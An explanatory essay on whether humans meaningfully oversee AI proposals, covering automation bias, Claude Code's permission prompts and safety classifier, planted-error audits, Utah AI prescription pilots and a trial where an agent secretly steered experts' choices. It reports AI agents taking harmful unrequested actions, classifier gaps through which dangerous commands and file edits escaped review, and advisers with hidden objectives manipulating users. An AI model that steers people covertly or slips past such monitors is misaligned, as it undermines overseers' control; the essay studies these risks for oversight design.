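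Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The clearest experimental estimate of the bias comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell sharply, from 82% to 46%.

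People can also give AI output too little weight, as radiologists did in a randomised study described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report. AI assistance didn't improve the average accuracy of the 227 radiologists, although the AI alone had outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure. An acceptor who refuses more often is therefore not necessarily a better one.

### Permission requests in Claude Code

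In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97%. When the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users refused 39% of the time.

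Nearly all of the commands may have been harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. The users' settings are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

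To find out how well people were checking, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions and can block them. The published totals give this breakdown:

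| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so human review added about 0.6 percentage points.

The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Even as inattentive as they were, they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Apparently the dangers that the classifier overlooked were also harder for people to see.

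Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands in long sessions, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking through quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the test at random.

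Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gains if customers accept an agent that interrupts them less. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so an engineer would probably catch more than 13.6% in her company's live systems. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic also reports that, among real-use sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But most users had picked their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

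Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and commentator, accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to confirm every step. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any such classifier can stop an agent from following ordinary-looking setup instructions that install a malicious package. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found that the classifier missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported, especially because some file edits escaped review.

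Human review does sometimes work. The UK AI Security Institute has described an incident in which a human reviewer rejected an agent's harmful change.

### Forming a view first

A popular remedy is to make people decide before they see the model's advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI that was getting worse. They call all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's advice before they heard each recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

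The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its advice so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, then in six, then in five, and in none of the last ten. In those last ten, the picture that went with each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. Answering before seeing the AI's advice didn't help overall. In the last ten cases, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance. But the initial answers of those who answered first had not become less accurate, so people were giving up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that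 the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a doctor is right with probability *h* on her own and the AI with probability *a*, their mistakes are independent, and there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, she gives way a share *g* of the time, whoever is right. She gains when the AI is right and she is wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *h*), and loses in the opposite case, which has probability *h*(1 − *a*). The difference is *a* − *h*, so her final accuracy is

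*h* + *g*(*a* − *h*)

Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time alone and defers to the AI in 40% of their disagreements. She will be right 81% of the time with an AI that is right 90% of the time, 65% with one that is right half the time, and 45% with one that is always wrong. Deferring at the same rate raises her accuracy with the first AI but lowers it with the other two. To protect her accuracy, she has to defer less often as the AI gets worse.

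The participants had little reason to do that, because they got no feedback on which answers were right. On five-point scales, their trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, and their confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Schlicker and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues from 2021 and by de Jong and colleagues from 2025 in which designs that force people to think reduced over-reliance. This research usually compares such designs with giving people a recommendation and an explanation straight away, which lets them accept the advice without looking at the case. Making them answer first prevents this. In the heart-sound trial, even the people who saw the advice first had to listen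 to the recording, and they got no written argument for the AI's answer, so carelessness was probably less of a problem. The remaining problem was self-doubt about a difficult judgement, which writing down an answer doesn't resolve.

Experts also defer to AI in less clear-cut cases. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent. A coin flip had decided beforehand which of two defensible options the agent would argue for at each step. The agent's preference made participants who had already chosen an option 53 percentage points more likely to switch.

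It is still worth having the hiring manager write a note on each applicant before she sees the model's assessment. The note makes her read the application and gives the company a record of what she thought beforehand. Without one group's recorded first answers, Schlicker and colleagues could not have told that people were abandoning correct answers. The company could also let her change her mind freely but ask her to write down which fact in the application, rather than the model's ranking, changed it. This would be a sensible addition, though none of these experiments tested it.

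A company also shouldn't expect the individuals who approve a model's proposals to notice that the model is getting worse. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a doctor who reviews ten cases will see about three extra errors, and she may not recognise them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect the decline because they can track results across many patients.

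### Fewer and larger decisions

The contrast between commands and plans in Claude Code suggests asking people for approval less often, and on larger decisions, but it doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. A user may refuse a safe plan because she prefers another approach, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. Nobody has reported a test that plants a dangerous step in a plan and counts how many users catch it.

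Asking people to make fewer decisions still makes sense, because they can spend their time where they can add something. A reviewer who gives 100 commands 30 seconds each spends 50 minutes a day on them. In the same time, she could give ten minutes each to five decisions, such as two plans, two finished patches and one irreversible command. Programs can allow harmless commands, such as reading a file, and refuse forbidden ones. At Adobe, for example, one team's agent builds and checks web pages in auto mode, and engineers then review the finished changes.

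Bundling changes can also hide mistakes, because one bad line is easy to miss in a patch that changes 40 files. The team should limit patch size and have the model submit risky changes separately, such as changes to how users log in. Approving a plan also shouldn't count as approving every command the model later proposes.

The hiring manager would do better to approve the criteria once and then carefully read 15 rejected applications chosen at random. Approving 190 rejections one by one would be pointless.

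### Planted errors

Anthropic's trial also demonstrates a method any team can use, which is to occasionally give the acceptor a proposal the team knows is bad and record whether she refuses it. Airport screening software does something similar when it inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag.

A software team could run it as follows:

1. Collect faulty patches that the model really wrote and that engineers caught only later.
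2. Put about one a week into the reviewer's normal queue, at random times, with nothing to distinguish it from the others.
3. Make it technically impossible for a planted patch to reach the live system, whatever she decides.
4. Tell her the result straight away, so that she learns from a miss and doesn't waste an afternoon fixing a fake patch.

Suppose she catches 12 of 20 planted patches over 20 weeks. Her catch rate is about 60%, although with so few cases it could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The team can use this rate to estimate how many real faults she missed. If she refused six real harmful patches in the same period, there were probably about ten, and about four got through. This estimate works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The team should therefore plant the model's own past mistakes, because obvious faults would make her catch rate look too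 high.

Planting errors probably makes reviewers more vigilant as well as measuring their vigilance, because they see a bad patch at least once a week and know that somebody will notice if they miss it. None of the trials described here measured that effect. The team should tell reviewers in general terms that it plants errors, and use the results mainly to change the workload or the tools. If the team uses the results to punish reviewers, they will protect themselves by refusing anything doubtful, and good patches will pile up. The team should also count wrongly refused patches to guard against this.

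Using fake applications is harder in live hiring, because one could take an interview slot from a real applicant. To prevent this, the company can add a fake application to the pile and reveal it before anyone sends an invitation.

### Information, time and warnings

An acceptor needs evidence from a source other than the proposer, and some of the best support for this comes from tests of a machine verifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

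People would probably benefit from the same kind of context. A request to run `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved changes to a project, looks routine to anyone who has seen it a hundred times, but adding "This will delete three days of Maria's work" would keep it from looking routine. A program should take that fact from the project itself, because the model seeking approval is a poor source for it. This remedy has limits, since many participants in the heart-sound trial followed the wrong advice even though they had the actual recording.

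Reviewers also need protected time. If the model writes 30 patches a day and each takes 20 minutes to check, the team needs ten hours of review a day. A team that has set aside only three hours can check nine patches. It then has to limit the model to nine patches a day, hire more reviewers, or decide which patches don't need a human check. If it does none of these, reviewers will skim the patches to keep up.

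There is little direct evidence that protected time improves decisions. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, but this didn't prevent their errors. The fall in detection during long Claude Code sessions suggests that taking breaks or handing over to a colleague might help more than spending extra minutes on each request. A team could test this by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch in their first and third hours.

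Warnings are easy to add, but their effects seem modest. In Malin and colleagues' hiring experiment, people warned about system errors opened more profiles, but telling people that they were responsible had no clear effect. Training in how AI works doesn't fully protect people from its errors either. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, trained doctors diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors who got suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

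A specific warning should work better than a general one. "Check the dates, because this model often misreads them" gives the manager something to check, while people soon stop noticing "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of every page.

### When to let a machine accept

If human reviewers catch few bad proposals and a machine catches most of them, it may be more honest to let the machine decide what to accept. Anthropic has done this for routine actions in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in recent versions use a classifier by default to approve or block actions. Manual approval returns if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

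The state of Utah is trying a more gradual handover in medicine. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from a company called Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments for the skin. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, the review has three stages:

- a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients;
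- physicians review the decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient;
- from then on, they check a weekly sample.

Physicians lose the right to accept prescriptions at patient 101. From then on, a prescription takes effect before any person has looked at it, and the physicians only monitor. Unless a separate program can block a prescription, the same system both proposes and accepts it. The arrangement is reasonable for acne largely because the short list of treatments limits how much harm the system can do. The company also remains accountable under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for 12 months, makes the company fully responsible for its monitoring and operation, and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

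Even if the physicians find no errors in a test of 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a drug that could kill someone.

A related pilot, in which an AI from a company called Legion handles prescription renewals, has explicit pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the AI passes only if they agree with it more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the pass mark rises to 99%. After that, random samples are reviewed each month.

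Fixing the pass mark in advance is a good idea, but agreement is the wrong thing to measure if the reviewers have stopped checking. A physician who approves everything agrees with the AI 100% of the time, so the AI passes easily. In a better test, a second physician decides a random share of the cases without seeing the AI's answer. This avoids the problem in the heart-sound trial, because the second physician has no AI advice to defer to. The organisers could also plant some wrong prescriptions in the first stage and move on only if the physicians catch most of them.

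Agreement can also be too narrow a measure because a physician who only decides whether to renew a prescription may agree with the AI every time and never consider whether a better drug exists. In an earlier Utah pilot run by Doctronic, the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, which would fall well short of Legion's pass mark, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had urged the state to suspend the pilot, partly because patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

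Checking only a sample of decisions works once errors are rare and no single error would be a disaster. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and recognise every error. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, they will find at least one error in about 18% of weeks. If its error rate rises to 5%, they will find one in about 64% of weeks, so they should notice the change within a month or two. The organisation should decide beforehand what result would make it return the acceptance right to a person, because by the time that result appears, it will be used to the savings.

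A software team can do the same for small patches that are easy to undo. It should first test the reviewer and the machine verifier on the same patches. If the reviewer adds as little as the testers did in Anthropic's trial, her time is better spent reviewing plans, changes that can't be undone, and a random sample of the patches the machine accepted.

Hiring doesn't meet these conditions, because the company can't count the machine's errors and a rejected applicant can't easily undo the decision. A program can reasonably decide whether a nursing licence is valid, as long as the applicant can challenge a mistake. The manager should still choose whom to hire, and should have enough time to read the ten applications.

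## Finding out whether the proposer is in effect deciding

A manager can read all ten applications carefully and still make a choice that the model has largely determined. How freely she decides depends on what else she could choose, what information she has that the model lacks, and how much a recommendation influences her. Economic theory covers the first two fairly well, but measuring the third requires an experiment.

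### What a veto is worth

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, 1978) studies a public agency that wants a large budget and has to put it to a vote. Voters can only say yes or no, and if they say no, a fallback budget applies.

The same reasoning applies to a patch. Suppose a number from 0 to 10 describes how much of an old module the patch rewrites. The reviewer would like 5 and prefers whichever option is closer to it, while the model's proposals are aimed at reaching 10.

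| The reviewer's position | What she accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If she refuses, an engineer's small fix goes in (2) | Anything from 2 to 8 | 8 |
| If she refuses, the old code stays as it is (0) | Anything from 0 to 10 | 10 |
| She can change the patch before merging it | She sets the number herself | 5 |

In the first row, the fallback is 3 away from what she wants, so she accepts anything up to 3 away on the other side. (This assumes she says yes when she is indifferent.) For any fallback *r* between 0 and 5, the proposer gets 10 − *r*. Each step that makes the fallback worse for her moves the result one step in the proposer's favour.

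In the first two rows, the reviewer ends up exactly as far from her ideal as if she had refused, so her veto only keeps her from doing worse than the fallback. With the right to amend, she gets her ideal. The acceptor in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's theory of delegated search did better with only a veto because she could commit to a minimum in advance. Similarly, if this reviewer could convincingly promise to refuse anything above 6, she would get 6.

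The result assumes a proposer that makes one offer and knows both the reviewer's ideal and her fallback. A coding model that tends to rewrite too much would offer 10 every time. With the small fix available, the reviewer would refuse and end up at 2, which is as bad for her as 8. But a model trained on approval could learn roughly the largest change she will accept. A team should therefore be suspicious if patches are repeatedly only just acceptable to its reviewers.

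### Why a better proposer gains control

Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model describes what happens when the proposer knows more than the approver. A boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is good. Some projects are so bad that neither would choose one without information. If the boss finds out, she chooses her own favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because it is better for her than doing nothing. She has formal authority throughout, but he has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't.

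Let *E* be the probability that she finds out and *e* the probability that he does. Her favourite is worth *B* to her, and his is worth a fraction *α* of that. If it costs her *g*(*E*) to find out with probability *E*, her expected benefit is

*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · *αB* − *g*(*E*)

When she makes a little more effort, she gains *B*(1 − *αe*) for each unit of probability it adds, because her choice sometimes replaces his. That gain shrinks as *e* or *α* rises, so she tries less to learn for herself when the proposer is better or its favourites are closer to hers.

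Suppose a hiring manager values the best hire at 100 points and the model's favourite at 80, and finding out who the best hire is with probability *E* takes 50*E*² points of effort. Her best choice is then *E* = 1 − 0.8*e*.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| The model identifies its favourite | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
| The manager finds out for herself | 60% | 28% |
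| The model in effect decides | 20% | 65% |
| Value to the manager, after her effort | 58 points | 76 points |

With the stronger model she gives up most of the control and gains 18 points, so she isn't being lazy. She does badly if she is wrong about how well the model's favourites suit her. If the stronger model's favourite is really worth 30 points to her and she hasn't noticed, she ends up with about 44, less than the 50 she would have got without any model.

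Aghion and Tirole found that a boss who interferes a lot discourages her subordinate from investigating, which gives companies a reason to leave people alone. A manager has less reason to avoid overruling an AI model, because it goes through the 200 applications whether or not she overruled it last time.

### The hiring choice in bits

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much of the choice the model settles. One *bit* is one halving of the options. Picking one applicant from 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If the model cuts the 200 to ten, that takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so it has settled about 57% of the choice before the manager looks at any applicants.

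This calculation is only an illustration because it assumes all 200 applicants are equally likely to get the job. If 150 of them lacked a licence the job requires, any procedure would have dropped them, and the model settled 41% of the choice among the other 50. If the manager seriously considers only the top three names, the model has settled 79% of the original choice. We also can't tell from the count whether she would have made the same cuts herself.

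### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that when experts work with an agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, but the expert decides what to measure and how to read unclear evidence. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested this assumption in the randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026.

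The 50 participants had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate cause from coincidence. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code on data from an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3–4%. Each participant had to deliver an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

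On the way there, each analyst had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs;
- whether to compare the farms' productivity levels, with adjustments, or to compare how much each group of farms changed over time (a method called difference-in-differences);
- whether the answer should cover all the members or only the farms that had enrolled;
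- whether to count every farm equally or to give more weight to those that produce more.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. For each of the four choices, and for the recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make a strong but honest case for that option. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent was not to falsify data and was to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

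Across the four choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. The flip rate was 72 percentage points, which is consistent with that level of agreement. If the coin is fair and people agree with the agent 86% of the time, they choose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favours it and about 14% of the time when it favours the other, a difference of about 72 points.

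According to Cornelißen, the researchers attribute the agent's influence to its arguing for only one option. It seldom explained why a competent person might choose differently, and in 77% of decisions it stated its side before the analyst had taken one. In 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even among those who had already taken a side, 60% gave it up when the agent disagreed. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that research experience, education and self-rated expertise didn't reliably reduce the effect.

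Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Nobody guessed that its preferences had been set in advance, and the analysts who always followed it were as confident as everyone else.

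### The final recommendation, and other limits

The coin flip for the recommendation itself had a much weaker effect. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but this wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also made them 23 points more likely to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate, which wasn't significant either. With only 50 people, both estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with anything from no effect to about 35 points.

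The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because the four choices affect whether the estimated gain clears the board's bar. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the agent's leans on the four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and had only 50 people across 16 possible combinations of leans, so I would treat the 82% as suggestive.

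The main objection to the headline figure is that the researchers had told the agent to argue for one side. An ordinary agent might mention both options and let the analyst pick. The study also used a single task with made-up data, and the decisions had no real consequences. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers publicly registered their plan only after 17 participants had started.

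The 86% therefore probably overstates how often an ordinary agent's proposal determines the decision. But Wilson and colleagues found an even larger difference, 81 points, when a biased model recommended applicants for well-paid jobs, so large flip rates aren't limited to statisticians.

### Was it a mistake to follow the agent?

On any single choice, both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no error that a reviewer could point to. Research on over-reliance usually looks at cases where the AI is right or wrong, so its framework doesn't apply here.

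The agent may also have made the work much better. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. However, the coin flips decided which option the agent favoured, not who had an agent. All 50 analysts in the trial had one, so the people who worked with AI and those who worked without it may have differed in skill or effort. The gap is big enough that I doubt this explains all of it, and a company that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence could easily end up with worse analyses.

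Delegating doesn't always improve the work, though. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. Expertise seems to have helped there because the output could be plainly wrong. An expert who checks only for errors has no reason to reject either of two reasonable options.

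The harm from deference depends on where the proposer's preferences come from, which users are bad at judging. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, then consulted an AI adviser and rated them again. One option was the best by design, but some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse one, and some of these also used known influence tactics. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants still called the adviser with only the hidden objective helpful, and 79% said the same of the one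 that also used influence tactics.

People were fairly content in both the farming trial, where following advice was harmless, and this experiment, where it was a mistake. A company therefore can't find out whether following its model's advice is harmless or a mistake by asking its managers whether they like the model.

### Foss on independent judgement

Nicolai Foss, a management scholar, discussed the trial in an essay of 7 November 2026, *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?*. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) recounts that Foss used Aghion and Tirole's distinction to explain why the result matters. He wrote that an agent "can exercise substantial influence over a decision without formally making that decision." He cautioned that the study doesn't show that experts generally defer to AI agents this often, and that deferring isn't always bad, because an AI may catch errors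 or suggest better assumptions.

Foss thinks oversight needs expertise, independent judgement and effective authority, by which he means time, information and freedom from pressure to approve. He believes the trial bears mostly on independent judgement. A reviewer who adopts the agent's assumptions before looking at the evidence may check everything conscientiously and still provide little scrutiny. Heil gives an example from a workshop with a Microsoft Copilot customer. The users dutifully checked that the sources behind an answer existed, but not whether anyone had updated them in 2026, and nobody had.

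Foss also has a longer-term worry about expertise. He draws on Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in a 1983 analysis of automation that people who no longer do the routine work are still responsible when something unusual happens, and may have lost the practice they need to handle it. If junior analysts accept the agent's choices for five years, it isn't obvious how they would learn to judge competing ones. Foss expects a single persuasive recommendation to encourage deference, but he expects competing approaches with stated assumptions to support judgement, so he doesn't conclude that AI is bad for learning. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, since every analyst got an agent that argued for one side.

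### Agreement among people who use one model

The researchers also ran an agent without the hidden instructions 123 times, and it chose the same combination of options in 91% of runs. So an ordinary agent also tends to choose particular options, and these are much the same for everyone who uses it.

This makes agreement between people less informative. Suppose three analysts, working alone, are each equally likely to choose either of two methods. All three then agree 25% of the time by chance. If they all use an agent with the same preference, and each follows it 86% of the time, they agree 64% of the time, although nobody has learned anything new about which method is better. Foss makes the same point about three departments that recommend the same investment after consulting the same AI, because their three approvals may rest on only one evaluation. Herdagdelen and colleagues warned about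 such false consensus, including in the safety reviews of AI systems.

In hiring, this harms the applicants. If each company's model wrongly drops a good applicant half the time, she will almost certainly reach at least one manager when ten companies use ten different models, but she may reach none when all ten use the same model. No company could discover this from its own records.

A second opinion therefore counts for more if it comes from someone who hasn't seen the model's view.

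### Why the override rate can't settle it

Companies most often have the override rate, but a low rate is weak evidence of whether the proposer is in effect deciding. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the reviewer never refuses a patch. Her override rate is zero whether the result is 8 or 10, and it would also be zero if the AI proposed exactly what she wants. The high approval rates in Claude Code are just as hard to interpret.

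Suppose two managers have hired from the same model's shortlists for some time, and the company sometimes hides the ranking from them:

| | Ms Carter | Ms Diaz |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate when she sees the ranking | 10% | 10% |
| Hires the model's first choice when she sees the ranking | 90% | 90% |
| Hires the model's first choice when she doesn't | 80% | 15% |

Ms Carter mostly agrees with the model, and the ranking moves her by 10 points, compared with 75 for Ms Diaz. Nobody could have told the two women apart using only the first row. Even Ms Carter's 80% doesn't prove that the model is right, because she may have the same prejudices as the people whose decisions the model learned from.

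A high override rate doesn't prove independence either, because a manager who rejects the proposer's first choice a third of the time may be taking its second choice instead.

### Why asking people, or reading the transcript, isn't enough

The trial is a good reason not to rely on managers' own accounts of how much the model influenced them, although asking them is the easiest audit. In the trial, 86% of choices were the ones the AI agent favoured, but only 15% of participants mentioned this. The problem also occurs without AI, as in an experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listed price swayed their judgement as strongly as it swayed that of undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely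 denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement.

Another approach is to count how many decisions each party made. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each, and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write.

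This helps show what people delegate openly, but it doesn't measure influence. An analyst who tells the agent to "use yield per hectare" would presumably be credited with that decision, even if the agent had just argued for it for three paragraphs. The line between planning and execution is also blurry, because weighting farms by production looks like a technical detail but could determine whether the service survives.

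### An audit

To measure influence, a company has to change what the proposer does and see whether the decisions change with it. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. **Record what the model did before anyone decides.** The record should include every option it had, the ones it dropped, the order it used and any default it set. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader recommends something similar, so that companies can see who shaped a decision as well as who signed it.
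2. **Randomise the order or the recommendation.** When two options are about equally good, a coin flip decides which one the model appears to favour, and the company calculates the flip rate.
3. **Withhold the recommendation on a random sample.** The model still makes one, but the acceptor doesn't see it. The company then compares how often she makes the model's choice with and without seeing it, as with Ms Carter and Ms Diaz.
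4. **Restore some omitted options.** The company adds an applicant or two from the 190 to the shortlist, chosen at random and unmarked.
5. **Compare the results.** Wherever anyone can judge quality, somebody who doesn't know which version the acceptor saw should judge the decisions.

For the second step, a software team could have the model write two patches that fix the same bug in different ways and both pass the tests. A coin flip determines which patch the model recommends, and the model makes an honest case for it. If reviewers nearly always merge the recommended patch, the model is in effect choosing the program's design, even if the team's procedures assign that choice to the reviewers.

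In live hiring, randomising the recommendation is harder to defend, because a candidate could miss out on the job as a result. The company should do it only where it can't rank one finalist above the other, or on old vacancies with managers who weren't involved in them. Randomising the order of the list is much easier to defend, since alphabetical order is arbitrary too. In either case, the company should tell managers in general terms that it runs such tests.

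Suppose managers prefer a restored applicant to everyone on the original shortlist only 1% of the time. Because the filter omits 190 applicants for each vacancy, it still leaves out an average of nearly two whom the manager would have preferred to the whole shortlist. If the company restores 50 applicants and managers choose none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Restoring applicants can therefore expose a bad filter fairly quickly, but it would take hundreds of restored applicants to show that a filter is good.

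Withholding the recommendation has a different weakness. A manager who has seen a model's rankings for a year may have learned to choose as it does, and may go on making the same choices when the ranking is hidden. The comparison then understates how much the model has influenced her. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about designing experiments for people who are exposed to an algorithm repeatedly. A simple precaution is to start withholding recommendations in the first week, while her judgement is still independent.

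### How many decisions it takes

Suppose managers choose an option 60% of the time when the model favours it and 40% when it favours the alternative, a flip rate of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs the following number of decisions in each arm:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.4, this is 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95. The company needs 190 decisions altogether. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

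| Chosen when favoured, and when not | Flip rate | Decisions per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 389 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 95 |
| 70% and 30% | 40 points | 21 |

An effect as large as the one in the Anthropic trial would show up within a couple of dozen decisions. Even a small company can therefore find out whether it has a serious problem, although it can't establish that the proposer's influence is negligible.

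A software team that merges ten patches a day could collect 190 suitable decisions in a month or two. A company that hires twenty people a year would need nearly ten years, and would have replaced the model several times by then. The company would do better to study which applicants managers invite to interview. With ten applicants on each shortlist, twenty vacancies give 200 such decisions a year. These decisions aren't fully independent, since inviting one applicant leaves fewer places for the rest, so the company should aim for more than the formula requires.

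The company should also flip the coin separately for each decision. If it instead shows recommendations to some managers and hides them from others, differences between the managers get mixed up with the effect of the model. The required sample size also increases. With ten decisions per manager and a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same manager, it rises from 95 to about 180.

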